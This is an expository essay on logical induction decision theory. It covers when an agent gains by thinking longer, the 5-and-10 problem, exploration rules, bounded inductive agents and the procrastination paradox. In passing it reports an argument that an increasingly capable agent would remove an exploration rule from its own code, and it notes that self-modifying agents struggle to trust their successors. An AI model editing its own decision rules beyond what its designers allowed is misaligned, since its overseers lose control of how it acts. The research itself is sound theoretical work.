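The value of waiting is how much better the best action is expected to look on day f(n) than today's favorite, a*, will look on that day. If today's prices give probability q to some other action looking better than a* by at least m on that day, the value of waiting is at least q × m, up to the vanishing error. It is positive when q × m exceeds that error.

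Here is the gain for several possible price movements in the bet on π, in the original units:

| Today's price of "even" | Possible prices tomorrow | Acting now is worth | Waiting is worth | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 or 0.46, equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 or 0.2, equally likely | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 or 0.7, equally likely | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 (60% chance) or 0.5 (40% chance) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
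| 0.8 | 1 (80% chance) or 0 (20% chance) | 0.56 | 1 | 0.44 |

In every row, the average of tomorrow's prices equals today's price, as No Expected Net Update requires. When the price moves to either 0.9 or 0.7, the agent's estimate improves, but it bets on even either way, so it gains nothing by waiting. When the price may fall to 0.5, waiting lets the agent avoid a bet worth −0.10 and pass instead, which is worth 0. This saves it 0.10 in 40% of cases, or 0.04 on average.

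So an agent can expect its prices to improve a great deal and still have no reason to wait, because it needs to expect improvements that could change its action. An inductor doesn't direct its computation at the question the agent faces, so many days of thinking could improve only prices that have no bearing on that action.

### What the argument depends on

If the payoffs depend on when the agent acts, then action a has a different payoff on day f(n), which we can call Y^a. Most of the derivation still works with Y^a in place of X^a, and it shows that waiting is worth at least as much as committing today to any one action and carrying it out on day f(n). But the last step now gives E_n(Y^a), today's expectation of the delayed payoff, which may be much lower than E_n(X^a). For example, an offer may expire at midnight, or the thinking itself may lower the payoff.

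If waiting lowers the agent's payoff by c and changes nothing else, the agent should wait only if the gain from waiting exceeds c. In the row of the table where waiting gains 0.04, losing 0.05 by waiting would make acting now better. A positive gain before subtracting c also doesn't determine how many days the agent should wait.

The theorems also require the agent's choice to depend continuously on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why with sentences that refer to their own prices. Let φ_n be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day f(n) is below 0.5". Suppose a correct bet on φ_n pays 1 and a wrong bet loses 1. Suppose also that the agent waits until day f(n) and then uses an exact cutoff, betting that φ_n is true if its price is at least 0.5 and false otherwise. But φ_n is false if its price is at least 0.5 and true otherwise, so the agent loses 1 every time.

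The claim "φ_n is true and its price on day f(n) is at least 0.5" is refutable, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price on day n tends to zero as n grows. So the agent would expect waiting to be worth −1 under the exact rule, while declining the bet today is worth 0.

The agent with continuous weights avoids the loss. On the day a sentence like this refers to, the sentence's price is so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The weights for the two bets are then almost equal, so the bets almost cancel.

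An exact rule is probably harmless for the digits of π, because they don't depend on anyone's prices. It differs from the continuous rule only when two actions are nearly tied, and nothing in the problem would make the truth go against the rule's choice in those cases. But the published theorems don't cover exact choice even here, so the step from "nearly best" to "best" is a judgment.

The number of actions has to stay fixed because the derivation adds a small error for each action. With three actions, the errors all vanish and so does their total, but if the list grew with n, the total might not vanish. The weights always add up to 1, so a more careful proof might handle some growing lists, but the derivation above doesn't.

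The derivation also applies to a sequence of problems that a program can write down quickly, and each later day should belong to only one problem. A strictly increasing deferral function, such as n+1 or 2n, ensures this. The errors all vanish only as n grows, so the gain in a particular problem could be smaller than the error in that problem.

Lastly, the derivation uses unconditional expectations, while LIDT uses conditional ones, so it assumes that on both days the agent's choice carries no extra information about the payoffs. It also directly supports only an agent that uses the forecast estimate to value waiting, not one that treats waiting as another action.

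### Trust and the value of evidence

Philosophers have also found the close connection between Self-Trust and the result about waiting in a more general setting. Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, asks how evidence can guide an agent that isn't certain what its own evidence supports. Good's proof assumes the agent is certain of this. Without that certainty, free evidence can make an agent's decisions predictably worse.

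Dorst's example, which comes from earlier work in epistemology, is a clock with an hour hand and no markings. The hand is equally likely to be at any of the twelve positions. You glimpse it, and your evidence rules out every position except the true one and its two neighbors. If the hand is at 2, you should give 1, 2 and 3 a probability of one third each, so you should be two-thirds confident that the number is odd, when it is even. If the hand is at 3, you should be two-thirds confident that the number is even, when it is odd. The glimpse misleads you about odd and even wherever the hand is, and you can work this out in advance.

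Suppose you can bet 1 on odd or even. Before the glimpse, either bet has an expected value of 0, but if you use the glimpse to decide, you are certain to lose 1. The puzzle requires you to be unsure what your own evidence supports, because if you knew that it left exactly 1, 2 and 3 open, you could infer that the hand was at 2. Dorst thinks no correct theory of evidence should permit this description of the case, although some philosophers accept it or something like it.

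The sentence about its own later price has the same structure, because an agent following the exact rule can predict that its later opinion will be wrong. The trouble with the clock comes from uncertainty about what your present evidence supports, which the inductor's introspection results limit. As n grows, an inductor becomes nearly certain whether its price for φ_n lies in a given range, except when the price is very close to the edge of the range. But the self-referential sentence causes trouble because its truth depends on which side of the edge its price falls.

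Dorst argues that Reflection, a natural principle for ruling out the clock, is too strong. Under Reflection, if you learn that the evidence supports a claim to exactly degree t, you should be exactly t-confident of it. Dorst's counterexample is an engineer, Mil, who is 0.7 confident that a plane is safe. One colleague is 0.9 confident, the other is 0.5 confident, and Mil isn't sure which of the three has read their shared evidence correctly. She was inclined to be less confident than 0.7 but moved up out of respect for the 0.9 colleague. If she learns that 0.7 was exactly right, she learns that this colleague was wrong, so she should drop to about 0.6.

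Dorst's replacement, Trust, says that if you learn that the evidence makes a claim at least t-likely, you should be at least t-confident of it. If Mil learns that the right confidence is at least 0.7, she rules out only the colleague at 0.5, so she has no reason to go below 0.7. Trust also has to hold after you condition both your own probabilities and the evidence's probabilities on any further claim.

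He then defines valuing evidence to mean that, for every decision problem, doing what the evidence recommends has at least as much expected utility as any particular option. Dorst proves that a model of an agent's evidence satisfies Trust exactly when it satisfies this condition. He says that he arrived at Trust by working on the puzzles and only later noticed a very similar theorem about decisions, which the economist John Geanakoplos had published in 1989.

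In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to experts. Many experts are modest, meaning they aren't certain that others should defer to them. Principles like Reflection become inconsistent for such experts, and a popular weaker version lets you defer to someone you regard as reliably wrong. Dorst and colleagues define deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of your own. For an agent considering whether to wait, the expert is the inductor on day f(n).

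Whether you expect to do better by deciding later depends on whether you trust your later prices. Suppose a ticket costs p and pays 1 if φ is true, and you would buy it later if your price for φ were then above p. If your current probability for φ, conditional on that later price being above p, is less than p, then you expect to lose money by buying the ticket, and you would do better to decide now to buy nothing.

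The logical induction results resemble Dorst's principle quite closely, since both use thresholds and both are weaker than exact Reflection. If you condition an inductor's prices on the self-referential sentence having a later price of exactly 0.5, the sentence gets a probability near 0, but if you condition on a later price extremely close to 0.5, it gets about 0.5.

The inductor also satisfies an approximate version of the requirement about further claims. Conditioning an inductor on a fixed sentence gives another logical inductor, so Self-Trust should also apply to the conditional prices, provided the sentence doesn't contradict the original axioms.

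Dorst's equivalence doesn't automatically carry over to inductors. His result covers every decision problem, in models whose probabilities obey the laws of probability exactly. An inductor's prices obey those laws only in the limit, and the derivation for waiting covers sequences of decision problems, with continuous choice and errors that vanish over time.

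## What do the guarantees say about one actual decision?

The argument that waiting is worthwhile covers an endless series of decision problems, but an agent making one decision faces a single problem in that series, at a particular n. The error terms in the argument go to zero as n grows, and Garrabrant and colleagues give no bound on how large n must be before they are small.

Suppose the bet on π is problem 50 in a series of similar bets. At today's prices, waiting is worth 0.56 and acting now is worth 0. The agent doesn't know when the errors in these prices will fall below 0.05 and stay there. If that happens by problem 40, the agent can rely on most of the gain from waiting. If it happens only after problem one trillion, the theorems give the agent no reason to believe the figure of 0.56.

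*Logical Induction* acknowledges that, for any particular φ and n, it is "hard to say" whether the inductor correctly prices on day n the claim that the price of φ on day n is above 0.7. The answer depends on whether the inductor has already learned how the claim relates to its own prices. The introspection theorem applies only to a whole sequence of such claims.

Even a very long run of decisions can go badly when the prices are sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster claim that the same remote digit of π is even. If nobody can predict these digits, 50% is the right price for each sentence. But the tenth cluster has a billion sentences. If its digit is even, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true, though the inductor priced them at 50%. If the next cluster's digit is odd, at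 least 90% of the sentences up to that point are false.

For sequences like this, where the share of true sentences never settles, the paper proves only that the average gap between price and truth returns close to zero again and again. If a fast program can work out each result before the inductor's next prediction, the paper proves that the average gap converges to zero.

### Changing the prices on any given day

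If you change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, in any computable way, it is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations. In their example, someone ruins an inductor's beliefs on day 23 by pricing every sentence at zero.

This is roughly because exploiting a market means making unlimited profits, and a trader can make only a limited profit in finitely many days. If a trader could exploit the altered market, a similar trader could exploit the original one by skipping the altered days and making the same trades on all the others.

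This theorem lets us make an agent wait or act. Suppose the agent treats waiting as one more action and decides on day 23. Its estimate of the expected utility of waiting then depends on the price of "the agent waits" and the prices of 23 sentences of the form "the agent waits and U > i/23". If we set the first price to 0.5 and the other 23 to zero, the expected utility of waiting is 0, so the agent acts today if any other action has a higher expected utility. If we instead set all 24 prices to 0.5, the expected utility of waiting is 1, and the agent waits unless another action also reaches 1.

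Both of the altered markets are logical inductors. We could alter the forecast estimate in the same way, by changing the prices of the claims about B, the value of the best action on the later day. So the logical induction criterion can't, on its own, require an agent to wait or to act on any particular day. This is an inference from the theorem, which the paper does not apply to decisions. We could also alter the prices on the first million days. An agent that will make only finitely many decisions could therefore get every one of them wrong while using the prices of a logical inductor.

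Garrabrant and colleagues accept that an inductor may sometimes jump to an unwarranted conclusion, such as being certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but they say it always corrects these errors. The correction helps an agent that can come back to the question, but not one that placed its only bet on day 23 and gets the correction on day 24.

The theorem concerns the criterion, but the paper's algorithm is more specific. Once we fix the orders in which it lists traders and tries prices, its day-23 prices are fixed too, and no one has altered them. So we might hope to learn more about a single decision by asking how fast this algorithm improves.

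### How long the prices take to settle

Garrabrant and colleagues say very little about speed. They chose their definitions for theoretical clarity rather than efficiency. They leave the algorithm's running time partly unspecified because it depends heavily on the two orderings just mentioned. They expect some tradeoff between how long an inductor computes each day and how quickly its prices converge, but leave the size of that tradeoff as an open problem.

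They do prove one limit, which applies to every logical inductor whose underlying theory can express statements about programs. Suppose we had a program that, given any sentence φ and any margin ε, named a deadline. If φ is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every day after the deadline. We could then find out whether any sentence at all is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

- The first looks for a proof of φ.
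- The second tries ever smaller margins and ever later days, looking for a day past the deadline on which the price of φ is still 1 − ε or lower.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If φ isn't a theorem, its price converges to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. One search always finishes, which tells us whether φ is a theorem. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of such a theory, so no program can compute the deadlines.

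An agent therefore has no general method for telling how long it must wait before a price is reliable, though it may be able to tell in particular cases. For example, it can estimate how long it will take to calculate a digit of π.

### What one more day costs

A "day" is one round of the algorithm, and the rounds get longer. On day n, the algorithm runs the first n traders, each for as many steps as its time limit allows. To keep the traders' budgeted copies within budget, it checks every way of marking the traded sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems released so far. For 100 sentences with no known connections between them, there are 2^100 ways, or about 10^30.

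It then searches for the day's prices by testing one list after another against all of these combinations, stopping at the first list that works. For 30 sentences priced in whole cents, there are about 10^60 possible lists.

The next day's prices are harder to compute because there is one more trader, the old traders have more time, and the price history is longer. The algorithm must also limit the traders to half the profit it could allow the day before, so its search for prices has to be more exact. An agent that waits from day 23 to day 24 may use more computation than it used in all the previous days together. If its deferral function is 2^n, it waits from day 23 until day 8,388,608.

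The theorems about waiting leave all of this out, because they assume thinking longer has no downside. They also don't tie a day to any particular amount of progress. If the inductor learns a pattern by checking the nth sentence on day n, it also learns to handle two new sentences a day, or n² sentences by day n, since a fast program can write down those sequences. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore call checking the nth sentence on the nth day a rather arbitrary choice.

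*Logical Induction* calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" in the introduction and later describes its running time as abysmal.

### How much does the criterion settle?

The criterion allows terrible prices on any given day and excludes some excellent ones. A researcher who posts online as Diffractor showed that a market fails the criterion if it uses a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day on, even though an agent using those prices would win every bet on the digits of π.

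It seems paradoxical that a trader could exploit prices that never change, but a rough argument helps explain it. The argument is an inference, and it ignores the rule that a trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Take an infinite list of yes-or-no questions that the axioms never settle. The trader buys a share in whichever answer to the first question has the lower price, for at most 50 cents. It then buys a share in that answer combined with the less likely answer to the second question, for at most 25 cents, and continues down the list. Together the shares cost at most a dollar. No theorem ever refutes any of these combinations, so there is always a plausible world in which every share pays out, and the trader's possible winnings have no limit. An ordinary inductor can prevent this by raising its prices as the trader buys, which isn't possible when prices are fixed.

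So the trader beats the limiting prices only on questions that the axioms don't settle. That counts as exploitation under the definition, but it needn't matter to an agent whose payoffs depend on a digit of π, which the axioms do settle.

One participant in an online discussion found Diffractor's result troubling for the whole criterion. Demski replied that he found it puzzling but far from damning. He said inductors still fit the intuition that thinking leads towards greater knowledge, because they come to trust their later opinions more than their present ones. He also described unpublished work, with most of the proof by Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that allows constant prices. He thought logical induction was interesting because one algorithm can satisfy the criterion for every deductive process. As he remembered the result, any method that satisfies the weaker criterion for every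 deductive process also satisfies the original one. He cautioned that the theorem might need further technical assumptions, and later said he had not written it up.

If that result is right, it answers the worry about constant prices quite well, because the choice between the two criteria hardly matters for an algorithm that has to work for every deductive process. But it doesn't help with a single decision. If we change such an algorithm so that it prices every sentence at zero on day 23, the closure theorem implies that it still works for every deductive process.

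### What the traders' budgets add

A better defence comes from the algorithm itself, because its budgets put a number on how long a specific error can survive. Since the trading firm can't gain more than $1 and its other copies can't lose more than $2, the copy of trader k with budget b can never make more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, in any plausible world. (This limit is an inference from the paper's proof.)

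Suppose the inductor keeps undervaluing waiting in some recognizable way, and trader number 10 makes 5 cents each time it bets against the error, never risking as much as a dollar. The trader's total profit can't exceed 3 × 2^11, or $6,144, so it can make at most 122,880 of these bets before the error has to stop. For trader number 100, the limit is about 1.5 × 10^32 bets.

These are worst cases, and the prices may well improve much sooner. But the limit is only on the number of bets, and a trader that can risk just a dollar may have to wait for one bet to pay out before it makes the next. If the results take years to arrive, the error can continue in the meantime without breaking the limit. The limit also doesn't restrict when the bets happen. The inductor could price something correctly for a long time, make the same mistake again on the day of the agent's decision, and still be within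 the limit.

A trader's place in the list also matters, because trader k joins only on day k. If the algorithm lists programs from shortest to longest, a 20-bit trader could be around number one million, so it would have no influence on a decision made in the first million days. But the proof works with any list that includes every polynomial-time trader, so a designer who knows which patterns matter can put the relevant traders first. This is probably the most useful option for someone who wants good early prices. The improvement would come from the designer's knowledge, though, since a bad ordering also satisfies the criterion.

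### Do the lessons carry over to practical reasoners?

Demski takes these results seriously for a different reason. He expects practical systems to come close enough to satisfying the criterion that many of the lessons will apply to them. He notes that much of this intuition could also come from online learning theory, which studies algorithms that improve their predictions as results come in. On this view, logical inductors are meant to clarify conceptual questions that arise in both abstract and practical settings, and it helps that their definition is precise enough to test ideas against.

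This has some precedent. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that weighs every computable hypothesis about the data but that no computer can carry out. Solomonoff induction's basic approach of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalizing complexity is now common in machine learning.

A skeptic in the same exchange compared decision theories that ignore the resources computation uses to designing a vehicle while ignoring drag. The skeptic thought the problems change drastically once a theory accounts for those resources.

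On the question of waiting, both of them seem partly right. Further thought is worth having only if it might change the agent's choice, and this doesn't depend on an endless sequence or a polynomial-time trader. It should hold for any reasoner with reasonable forecasts of its own later estimates, and a practical system could check its forecasts against its record. But the agent also has to compare the value of further thought with what it would lose by waiting, and here the skeptic's objection has more force than in most puzzles in decision theory.

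## Could the agent wrongly conclude that waiting is worthless?

The traders' budgets limit how long an error in the prices can last, but only if someone can make money by betting against it. Nobody makes money on a bet about what follows from an action unless the agent takes that action. If the prices undervalue an action, such as waiting, so badly that the agent never takes it, the error can last forever.

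### The 5-and-10 problem

The agent in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* should output 10, which gives twice the reward of outputting 5. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, the agent ends up outputting 5 every time.

His inductor resembles the one in the original paper, except that one trader starts with most of the money. Every day, this trader uses its money to hold E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) near 0 and E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) near 0.5. The agent compares the two numbers and outputs 5.

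To hold the first number near 0, the trader sells shares in sentences like "A_n = 10 and U_n > 0.5" for almost nothing. If the agent output 10, the trader would owe a dollar on every share. But the agent outputs 5, so these sentences are false and the trader owes nothing. The trader also loses no money on its bets about what happens when the agent outputs 5, because those bets are accurate, so it can do the same thing the next day.

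The other traders are too poor to move these prices much. A trader that knows 10 is better can't get rich from this knowledge, because its own bets about outputting 10 are void too. (Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process works out each day's output and utility before the next day. If the results take longer, the rich trader can use the same trick on a sparser sequence of days.)

A commenter asked Garrabrant whether a single rich trader was representative of the difficulty. Eisenstat replied that logical inductors are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to consider something like the worst case. He thought problems found this way probably correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question.

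The commenter also suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the price of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that the rich trader would still lose nothing. The trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the action, not merely if the market expects that the agent might.

### How waiting could go untried

The same construction works for waiting, although Garrabrant doesn't discuss this case. Suppose LIDT can also choose to wait. Each agent in the sequence faces a bet on a different remote digit of π, today's price of "even" is 0.5, and the digit will be known by day f(n). On the scale from 0 to 1, waiting is worth about 1 and passing 0.545.

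If a rich trader holds the conditional estimate for waiting near 0, every agent passes or guesses instead of waiting, and the trader never loses money. Each agent that passes gives up about 0.455, or 1 in the original units. This continues forever even though the prices come from a logical inductor. So an agent that evaluates waiting this way could wrongly conclude that waiting is worthless and never discover the mistake.

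A similar mistake seems possible even if no trader starts out rich. Suppose the first thousand bookmakers all withdrew their offers at midnight, so waiting paid 0. Traders that predicted this would have made money. If later bookmakers leave their offers open, a trader that still bets on 0 is wrong, but it loses money only when an agent waits.

Overestimating the value of waiting is less of a problem, because the agent then waits and the disappointing results lower the estimate. But an agent that always waits could undervalue acting at once.

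### Forcing the agent to try things

The usual remedy is exploration. Garrabrant's version adds two clauses to the agent's program, using a small number ε:

- If P_n("A_n = 5") is below ε, output 5.
- If P_n("A_n = 10") is below ε, output 10.
- Otherwise, output whichever has the higher conditional expectation, with ties going to 10.

This rule makes the agent do something whenever the market becomes confident that it won't. Garrabrant's talk *What Would I Do?* explains how such a rule produces something like random behavior without a source of randomness. Suppose the agent currently prefers 5 and ε is 0.01. If the price of "A_n = 10" were clearly above 0.01, the agent would output 5, and traders could profit by selling the sentence. If the price were clearly below 0.01, the agent would output 10, and traders could profit by buying it. So the price settles very close to 0.01, and the agent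 outputs 10 on roughly one day in a hundred, but no efficient trader can predict which days.

On those days, the rich trader loses money on its false bets. It can't do this forever, so the estimate for 10 eventually rises to about 1 and the agent switches. After that, the agent outputs 10 on all but about a fraction ε of the days. More exactly, the share of days on which it has output 5 keeps returning to about ε or less. With ε = 0.01, the agent's average utility is about 0.995.

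If we apply the same rule to waiting, the agent will occasionally wait even when its estimate for waiting is near 0, and someone will eventually lose money on a false estimate. The designer could also have the agent explore only by waiting. Thinking for another day is a fairly safe experiment for many decisions, but not when the agent must brake to avoid hitting a wall.

Exploration is much more dangerous for some other actions. *Musings on Exploration* (2018), a polemical post against exploration rules, gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward when close to the ground. It argues that an agent would probably remove an exploration rule from its own code as it became more capable. A commenter replied that the agent would keep the rule if it could recognize its usefulness.

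The post also notes that an agent might reasonably try something to learn from it, if it expected the knowledge to be useful later. But an LIDT agent cares only about its own round, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to test waiting when only later agents would benefit.

Another commenter partly defended exploration for one-off decisions. An agent with vast computing power can simulate simpler agents facing similar decisions and learn from their exploration, so most of the experiments don't happen in its own lifetime. For example, an agent with one chance to bet could learn about waiting by simulating simpler agents' bets.

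Exploration also creates two different reasons for taking an action, and the results may depend on which one applied. Garrabrant illustrates this by changing the utility to

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n("A_n = 5")) / 1000

The agent gains a little by outputting 10, but gains much more if the market assigns a high probability to its outputting 5. With ε = 0.01, an agent that nearly always outputs 5 gets about 0.104, and one that nearly always outputs 10 gets about 0.011. But the price is already set when the agent acts, and exploration is unpredictable, so on any given day outputting 10 earns 0.005 more than outputting 5. The agent learns to output 10 and loses the large reward.

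In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski describes the general problem: exploration tells the agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when others can see it coming. This doesn't matter for a bet on π. But suppose a seller lowers the price for buyers who are known to take their time. An agent that waits only on rare, unpredictable days would never get the discount, so it would learn that waiting is worth less than it really is. (In a puzzle called Troll Bridge, exploration itself triggers the disaster.)

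### Exploring less over time

The agent can lose less to exploration by letting ε shrink as n grows, but some ways of shrinking it fail. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017) considers an agent that explores on day n with probability 1/n, in a world where the choice matters most on days that are powers of 2. On days 2, 4, 8 and so on, it explores with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent can expect to explore about once across all those days. A rich trader could distort the prices on just those days and lose only a limited amount.

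The agent therefore has to explore infinitely often within every infinite set of days that an efficient program can pick out. If the bets with large stakes are rare and recognizable, the agent has to try waiting on those too, not only on easy, frequent bets.

The agent also doesn't see the result of waiting until after day f(n). *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) shows that slow feedback breaks the obvious proof that a shrinking rate of exploration still produces infinitely many trials. A trader that bets against overpriced exploration may pile up debts while it waits for the results. According to an update to the post, the difficulty goes away if the delay has a suitable computable limit. A deferral function probably provides such a limit, as long as the payoff arrives soon after the choice.

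### Decisions that need no trial

The agent can sometimes avoid this problem by valuing waiting at its forecast of B, the value of the best action at its later prices. The inductor's program determines B whether or not the agent waits, so traders that forecast B badly lose money even if no agent has ever waited.

But B can be forecast well and still be wrong. In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the rich trader also holds tomorrow's conditional expectation for 10 near 0. Then tomorrow's best action will look worth 0.5, and the agent will correctly forecast this. Thinking longer doesn't help because the later prices have the same flaw.

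The forecast helps only if the payoff of every action becomes known whichever action the agent takes. In the bet on π, the deductive process eventually computes the digit even if the agent passes. The designer can therefore define the payoff of betting in terms of the digit, without a condition about what the agent does, and every trade on that payoff wins or loses money.

After some decisions, you can find out how the options you rejected would have turned out. You learn which horse won a race even if you bet on another one, and the same goes for betting on whether a large number is prime, guessing which of two known programs will finish first, or choosing the shortest route on a complete map. After other decisions, you see only the result of the option you chose. If you eat at one restaurant, you don't find out how good your dinner would have been at another. Similarly, a doctor sees only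 how the patient responds to the treatment given, and a negotiator doesn't find out how the other side would have answered a different offer.

The agent must also know what effects the delay has. If it doesn't know whether bookmakers withdraw their offers at midnight, it can't find out from the bets' payoffs. It has to try waiting, read the rule, or get evidence from someone else's delay.

### Can a proof replace a trial?

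Eisenstat pointed out in reply to Garrabrant that ideas from proof-based decision theory can solve the simple 5-and-10 problem. He proposed adding the requirements that the inductor's prices always respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and that anything already proven have a price of 1.

This works because "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" has a very short proof. Once that sentence has a price of 1, "A_n = 10 and U_n is less than 1" must have a price of 0. So if "A_n = 10" has any positive price, the expected value of U_n conditional on A_n = 10 is 1, however much money the rich trader has.

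The fix should extend to some versions of waiting, though Eisenstat doesn't consider them. Suppose waiting means running an ordinary program that computes the digit and then betting on its output. The program has a short proof of correctness, so there is also a short proof, which doesn't require knowing the digit, that an agent that waits gets 1. With Eisenstat's requirements, the estimate for waiting would be 1 before any agent had tried it.

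The fix is less useful if waiting means consulting the inductor's later prices. Suppose the extra days will move the price of "even" to 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent will then win four bets in five. No short proof shows that it will win this particular bet, and working out the result in advance could take as much computation as waiting, so the agent has to generalize from other cases. Eisenstat said that the research was aimed at problems like this, where the agent doesn't have enough computing power to prove what its actions lead to. He expected them to require new ideas.

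### Hypotheses that have to deliver

Oesterheld and colleagues take a different approach in their theory of boundedly rational inductive agents. On each round, their agent faces a list of options, chooses one, and estimates only the reward it will get from that choice, as a number between 0 and 1. The theory leaves the rewards of the other options undefined.

The agent's choices depend on hypotheses, which are programs that also recommend an option and promise a reward on each round. The theory makes two demands:

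- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates can't be higher on average than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it infinitely often by choosing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if its record on these tests, the total of rewards minus promises, falls without limit.

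So the agent can't dismiss a promising hypothesis without evidence. In the 5-and-10 problem, the hypothesis "output 10 and get 1" is always correct. The agent can reject it only finitely many times, so the agent's average reward must approach 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction among hypotheses. On each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance on every round. These allowances add up without limit, so even a hypothesis that has lost all its money can eventually bid again. In the paper's example, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n × i²) on round n.

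To see how this would work for waiting, suppose the bet on π also includes the option "think first, then choose." One hypothesis always recommends passing and promises 0.545, and another always recommends thinking first and promises 0.95. The numbers that follow are calculated from the paper's auction, assuming that no other hypothesis bids higher.

If the thinking hypothesis is third on the list, its allowance reaches 0.545 after 76 rounds, and it outbids the passing hypothesis. The agent thinks first, wins the bet, and gets 1. The thinking hypothesis now has enough money to bid its full 0.95, and it makes another 0.05 each time it wins. From then on, the agent thinks first in every round. A rich hypothesis that favors passing can't prevent this by claiming that thinking is worthless, because it can only win the auction by promising more and paying for it.

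If the offer always expires at midnight, the hypothesis loses its money on the first trial. A second trial can happen after about 10,000 rounds, and a third after about 1.4 million. Repeated failure therefore makes the trials very rare without ending them, and the agent doesn't lose a fixed share of its rewards to exploration.

The theory's general results also imply that if thinking first always yields at least some amount of reward, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least that amount, even if nobody has proved this about thinking first. If thinking first wins only 80% of the time, in a pattern that the agent can't predict, its average reward still reaches at least 0.8. This covers the case that Eisenstat's fix seems unable to handle.

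Hypotheses can also do some of the computation. If a hypothesis can compute the digit within its allowed time, it can promise 1 and recommend the right bet, and the agent will learn to follow it without ever choosing to wait. A separate option to wait matters only for computations that exceed that time.

Again, these guarantees hold only in the long run. If the thinking hypothesis were tenth on the list instead of third, its first trial would come only after about 3 × 10^23 rounds. The theory also judges each choice only by the reward for the current round, so the agent ignores whether thinking about one bet leaves less time for the next. The requirement to keep testing is dangerous if a hypothesis predicts a high reward for an irreversible action.

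Oesterheld and colleagues considered maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's prices, but they explain that this fails because of the problem with untaken actions. Randomizing would help, though they don't want to require it of a rational agent. They conjecture that logical inductors with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build agents that meet their criterion. They leave open whether modifying the criterion could also give the agent coherent beliefs like a logical inductor's.

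Without such beliefs, the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues doesn't guarantee that the agent can forecast how much its later prices will improve. In the bet on π, an inductor can learn the value of waiting from digits that nobody bet on, but an agent that meets only their criterion has to learn it by waiting and seeing what it gets.

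## When should the agent stop thinking and act?

Suppose thinking uses no resources, the bookmaker's offer on the digit of π never expires, and the agent can postpone its bet as often as it likes. Then waiting another day never looks noticeably worse than acting, for the reasons given earlier, and often looks slightly better. But the argument for waiting relied on the agent acting on the later day. Since the agent can postpone again that day, it faces the same comparison and may well wait again.

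An agent that waits whenever tomorrow looks better can lose the whole payoff. Suppose the deductive process has released the digit, which is even, and the price of "even" rises on successive days from 0.99 to 0.999 to 0.9999, and so on. A bet on even is then worth 0.978, then 0.9978, then 0.99978. Because the bet is always worth more the next day, the agent never places it and gets 0, the same as if it had passed.

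### The procrastination paradox

Researchers at MIRI studied a purer version of this trap, with a button and an endless line of agents, one for each day. Each agent gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Every agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. This rule seems sensible, since pressing today adds nothing if someone will press later.

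The day-1 agent reasons that the day-2 agent will either press the button or leave it alone, and will leave it alone only after proving that a later agent will press. So if the day-2 agent's proofs are reliable, someone presses the button on day 2 or later. The day-1 agent now has its proof that a later agent will press, so it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button and everyone gets 0.

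The agents go wrong by trusting their successors' proofs, but an agent that plans to improve needs some such trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the "tiling agents" problem, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed in 2013. In this problem, an agent tries to make sure it can trust its future selves to help with its goals. To the agent, its future self is part of the environment, like a machine it has built. Waiting is a mild case of this problem, because today's agent leaves the decision to tomorrow's.

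An agent that acts only on proofs has trouble trusting even an exact copy of itself. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering a change to its own source code has the same problem, because it can't affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. The paper avoids this problem when the second agent can think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. An LIDT agent that waits resembles this restricted case, since the extra days change its prices but not its rule for acting on them.

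The same paper mentions two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a set level. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that shows the danger of an endless chain of trust. If each theory in an infinite series includes Peano arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, then every theory in the series has only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. This means that none of the theories is true of the ordinary whole numbers.

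This helps explain what happened with the button. The agents can prove that someone presses it on some day, yet nobody presses it on day 1, day 2 or any other ordinary day. What they prove can be true only if the press happens on a day with a nonstandard number, and no such day ever arrives.

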